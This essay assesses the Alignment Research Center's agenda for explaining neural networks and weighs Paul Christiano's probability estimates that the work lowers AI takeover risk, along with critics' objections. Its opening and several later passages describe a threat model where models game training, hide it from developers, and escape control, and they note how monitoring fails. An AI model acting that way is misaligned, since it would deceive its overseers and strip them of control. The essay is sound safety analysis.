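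### A backup in case other methods fail

Christiano's argument starts with current training methods, in which developers can set up situations that penalise bad behaviour and train a model until it does well in them. He fears this produces a model that still pursues a high score and has only learned to avoid penalties. If very capable, such a model might escape human control so that it could cheat freely. It would also have a reason to hide this from its developers, who would otherwise try to regain control and retrain it.

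He thinks there is a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods will "break down" before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He means that developers could no longer use those methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

He worries that many methods could fail at the same time. Adjusting the training process so that models behave better in new situations won't work if every sufficiently capable model learns to game its training however developers adjust the details. Monitoring and controls meant to stop a takeover attempt will stop working once people can't tell whether an AI assistant is right when it points out malicious behaviour. Researchers might also detect misalignment but find that nobody knows how to fix it.

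The world would then need a new approach, and Christiano expects people to have months or years to find one, not decades. He thinks even dramatic evidence of danger would probably not lead to a four-year delay. Immediate threats would take up much of people's attention. AI systems would help, but it might be hard to split a research problem among many copies of a model and finish in a few months, and people might not understand the answers soon enough to trust them. So he wants to do some of the thinking in advance.

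This is a good argument for having any backup plan. Christiano prefers ARC's because he thinks it would probably work even if all competitive training led models to game the training process. He says most other approaches depend on developers being able to avoid that outcome with small changes that don't make the models much worse.

### Two bets

ARC's plan depends on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Suppose someone simulates balls on a pool table, expecting them to spread out evenly, and finds that they gather on one side, or expects a search algorithm to succeed 1% of the time and finds that it succeeds 99%. Christiano writes that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood what was happening well enough for their calculations to roughly match the experiment.

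So far, people haven't explained neural networks the way they have explained other systems. Christiano could give GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, randomly generated maths problems and count how many it solved, but he couldn't calculate that rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks a network is much larger than the systems people have explained, but not fundamentally different from them. He calls this bet philosophically bold but very likely to be right.

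The other bet is that explaining an interesting phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of patterns by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated patterns, and Christiano hopes it could find the explanations too, if ARC knew how to set up the search. He calls this bet much riskier and gives it less than even odds.

The history of mathematics supports the first bet, that an explanation exists, better than the second, that finding it takes about as much effort as the discovery did. Mathematicians did find the heuristic reason for Chebyshev's observation about primes, but it took them many decades.

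A commenter said that ARC's plan sounded like a bet that P = NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists think this is false. Someone replied that the project might well fail, but that P = NP had little to do with it. ARC wants to watch the network being trained, so it can use the work that training has already done to find the structure. The comparison would be fairer if ARC had to explain any finished network from its weights alone.

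Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, make the method work with real-world data, and answer questions that random sampling can't. Even if both bets are right, ARC might not succeed. For example, if the first bet has a 90% chance of being right, the second has a 40% chance, and they are independent, there is a 36% chance that both are right. A 10% chance overall would then imply about a 28% chance of finishing the work in time if both are right.

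### From 20% to 19.6%

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by "a couple percent". His example is a reduction from 20% to 19.6%, which is 0.4 percentage points, or one fiftieth of the risk. He says that success would reduce the risk by a lot and that working on the problem now makes success significantly more likely, but he doesn't give numbers for either. The following split is therefore only an illustration:

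10% chance of success × 50% of the risk removed by success × 40% due to work done now = 2% of the risk

The last factor could mean that, without ARC's present work, someone would still have a 6% chance of reaching the same goals in time. ARC's work would then add four percentage points to the chance of success. Christiano's estimate also includes some smaller benefits, so this split attributes slightly too much to the main plan.

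| Chance of success | Risk removed by success | Share due to work now | Takeover risk, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 19.6% |
| 10% | 25% | 40% | 19.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 19.8% |
| 1% | 50% | 40% | 19.96% |

Halving any of the three factors halves the benefit, but in practice the chance of success matters most because people who have worked at ARC disagree about it so much. The benefit is ten times smaller if the chance is 1% instead of 10%, and there is no benefit if the chance is zero.

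A reduction of 0.4 percentage points would be a lot for a group with five full-time researchers. Christiano points out that if every project with similar resources were as promising, some would succeed and the risk would fall greatly. If each project independently removed 2% of the remaining risk, about 35 of them would halve it.

It is also uncertain how much success would help. In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano uses a chess program to illustrate what he would expect from an explanation. If the program sometimes chose to play badly, its estimated chance of winning should fall in those situations, even though the output would never contain the word "trying". Similarly, people could ask for the chance that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong, and that estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over.

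He admits that this wouldn't catch a takeover so well hidden that an investigation would miss it. To catch one, ARC would need a way to ask about both what people observe and what causes it, such as whether there is really a diamond in the vault. He has ideas for this, but calls them "far from a complete story".

Another commenter doubted that ARC could find everything relevant to alignment inside a model. Whether an employee did what a manager intended depends on what the manager wanted, what the employee was allowed to do and how the employee's actions affected other people, so an exact account of the employee's thinking wouldn't be enough to tell. This is a good reason not to expect ARC to solve the whole alignment problem. It matters less for Christiano's estimate, which is about takeover, because people can often agree that a coup is bad without agreeing about what would be best.

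Success could also have a downside that the calculation leaves out. One commenter pointed out that someone who could find compact explanations of an AI's abilities might use them to build equally capable systems more cheaply. The resulting faster progress could offset some of the benefit.

### Could the same people do more with existing methods?

Christiano himself gave what he called "one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC" when a commenter asked how existing methods could "scale" to superhuman AI if today's systems already aren't aligned. He replied that today's systems won't take over, and that developers could push existing methods much harder and significantly reduce the risk.

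If there is a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods break down, there is a 70% to 80% chance that they could work in principle. Christiano thought it fairly likely that they could work but AI would take over anyway because people hadn't used them well enough. In that case, improving the monitoring at an AI company might have done more good than working on explanations.

Another commenter thought this was hard to reconcile with Christiano's overall estimate of takeover risk, which is also roughly 20% to 30%. Christiano answered that people could still avoid a takeover if existing methods failed, by finding new methods or agreeing not to build AI they couldn't control. He didn't give a breakdown, but the two estimates are consistent if, for example, existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down, AI takes over in half of those cases, and it also takes over in 15% of the cases where the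 methods could have worked. The total risk is then about 24%. Nearly half of it comes from cases where better use of existing methods would have been enough, which shows why he takes the objection seriously.

ARC's tools might help in some of those cases too. But if developers don't use the methods they already have, they may not use ARC's either, especially if they make training much more expensive. Neyman, writing for ARC, was willing to accept a doubled cost, but a company competing with others might not be.

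The commenter who had questioned the word "scale" was much more pessimistic about existing methods. They thought that most of what people call alignment research was making more training tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no technique in use had a chance of working for much more capable systems. Christiano had more faith in such training, but didn't think it worth arguing about there. If the commenter is right, the case for a backup is stronger than Christiano claims, but that doesn't mean ARC has the right one.

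Christiano agrees that it makes sense for many people to work on existing methods, but argues that a few more people should work on something different. The objection is weaker against that claim than it would be against moving the whole field to ARC's agenda. Its strength also depends on the person, since a mathematician with little talent for engineering gives up less by joining ARC than someone who could run a company's monitoring system.

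### Reasons that ask less of the plan

The ARC staff member who replied to Matolcsi in 2025 thought the best case for the research was its intermediate goal, a formal framework for neural networks, which could be useful even if the full plan failed. In this view, low probability estimation and mechanistic anomaly detection are ways to test and refine ARC's plans, and ARC can revise or replace them.

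This is a good reason to keep going even if the chance of solving alignment is small. If anomaly detection turned out to be impossible, for example, the framework might still have other uses. But the possibility of other uses doesn't make the framework easier to build. Since the staff member found no compelling use for the framework that avoided empirical regularities, the argument relies heavily on the general expectation that understanding something so important will be useful.

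It is also closer to Matolcsi's view than it might seem, since he too expected that something useful might come out of the research. He thought people should give ARC credit for having a plan and, if the plan failed, should judge ARC's results as they would ordinary interpretability work. But he considered the research a suboptimal way to make AI safer, and believed his colleagues would leave if they were as pessimistic about the full plan as he was. The staff member's reply suggests that at least one of them might have had another reason to stay.

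The change of direction in 2025 encouraged Neyman. Besides the faster progress, he liked the new goal of matching random sampling because he thought there were good philosophical reasons to believe it was possible, researchers could check whether they had achieved it, and it had a useful application. These are good reasons to prefer the new goal to the old one, but they don't show how likely ARC is to reach it for a large trained model, and Neyman didn't give a probability.

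Winer hasn't given a personal reason for staying, but in his 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center he describes what he likes about its approach. ARC could estimate how often a model might do something catastrophic without first seeing it happen in testing. He also likes taking "a big, terrifying object" apart into pieces that can't conspire against anyone. Studying neurons one by one isn't enough, because many working together might scheme even though a single neuron can't. ARC tries to find pieces that are simple and unrelated to each other, and many of its estimates are sums of such pieces.

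Christiano didn't say why Hilton had decided to stay.

### Matolcsi's estimate of about zero

In his 2025 critique, Matolcsi gave the ambitious plan about a 0% chance of working. His colleagues, as he understood it, usually put the chance at 10% to 20%, and he agreed that the project would clearly be worth working on at those odds. So they disagreed mainly about whether the plan could work, not about how valuable it would be if it did.

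Matolcsi knew that 0% might sound overconfident. But he thought that if he raised the number just to seem less confident, he would "Pascal-mug" himself into working at ARC. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, a stranger asks for money and promises an enormous reward. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is large enough, even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Matolcsi feared that a tiny chance of preventing a global catastrophe could likewise justify working on almost anything.

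This explains why he distrusted small probabilities, but it isn't a good reason to choose zero. A plan's chance of working doesn't depend on what someone would have to do if that chance were higher. He wouldn't have had to stay if he had chosen a higher number, either. At 1%, in the illustration above, all of ARC's work would reduce the risk by 0.04 percentage points, and only part of that would be due to him. He could have compared his part with what he might achieve elsewhere. By his own account, he was contributing very little at ARC, so he had a good case for leaving even if he thought the plan had a small chance of working.

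The higher estimates also have weaknesses. Matolcsi reported the 10% to 20% second-hand, and Christiano hasn't shown how he arrived at 10%. Christiano's 2022 forecast about formalising explanations now looks too optimistic, which is a reason to treat his new estimate with caution. The new estimate is also no higher than the range Matolcsi remembered, despite ARC's progress since then. But the two estimates may be of slightly different things, because Christiano's requires ARC to finish before AI overtakes its researchers.

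Matolcsi wrote before most of that progress, and he described what would make him more hopeful. He would be "extremely impressed and surprised" if ARC found one method that could explain several neural networks trained to do different algorithmic tasks. If the method explained only networks that find the second-largest number in a list, he would want to examine it before changing his mind much. ARC has since beaten sampling on networks with random weights. But Matolcsi was writing about trained networks, and ARC has fully explained only very small ones, so it hasn't passed his test.

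### Six to twelve months

Christiano thinks ARC could discover that its bet has failed within six to twelve months, a period that ends between February and August 2027. He calls the bet "specific and falsifiable", but he hasn't named a result that would make him give up on it, so ARC could fail to explain a network for a year and still believe it was close.

In the comments, he called an explanation of the AlgZoo networks a huge milestone and said ARC was prepared to abandon any method that didn't scale as well as training itself. AlgZoo includes networks trained for several different tasks, so a single method that explained them all would probably satisfy Matolcsi's test too. If ARC had no such method by August 2027, that wouldn't prove the agenda impossible, but it would make Christiano's 10% much harder to defend.

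ARC's blog has had no newer post than Winer's overview, so it doesn't yet show how the test is going.

Christiano may also have less time than his August post suggests. On 9 September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he now saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He worried that AI systems might soon do all AI research and then rapidly improve themselves. OpenAI had predicted that this might be possible within 18 months. Christiano was extremely uncertain, and thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

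Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano also said in the statement that fully automated research could produce more algorithmic progress in six months than the field had made in the almost ten years since the transformer was invented. He expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without more robust alignment. This is consistent with his August view that existing methods might be enough, because he thinks developers could still make those methods much more robust.

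On the September statement's timeline, ARC needs a backup plan more urgently but has less time to finish one. If AI research is fully automated within several months, ARC may not know by then whether its bet has failed. If automation takes several years, ARC would have time to find out and perhaps to build something useful. The schedule could still be tight, because Winer expects it will be years before ARC can test its ideas about what to align an AI to.
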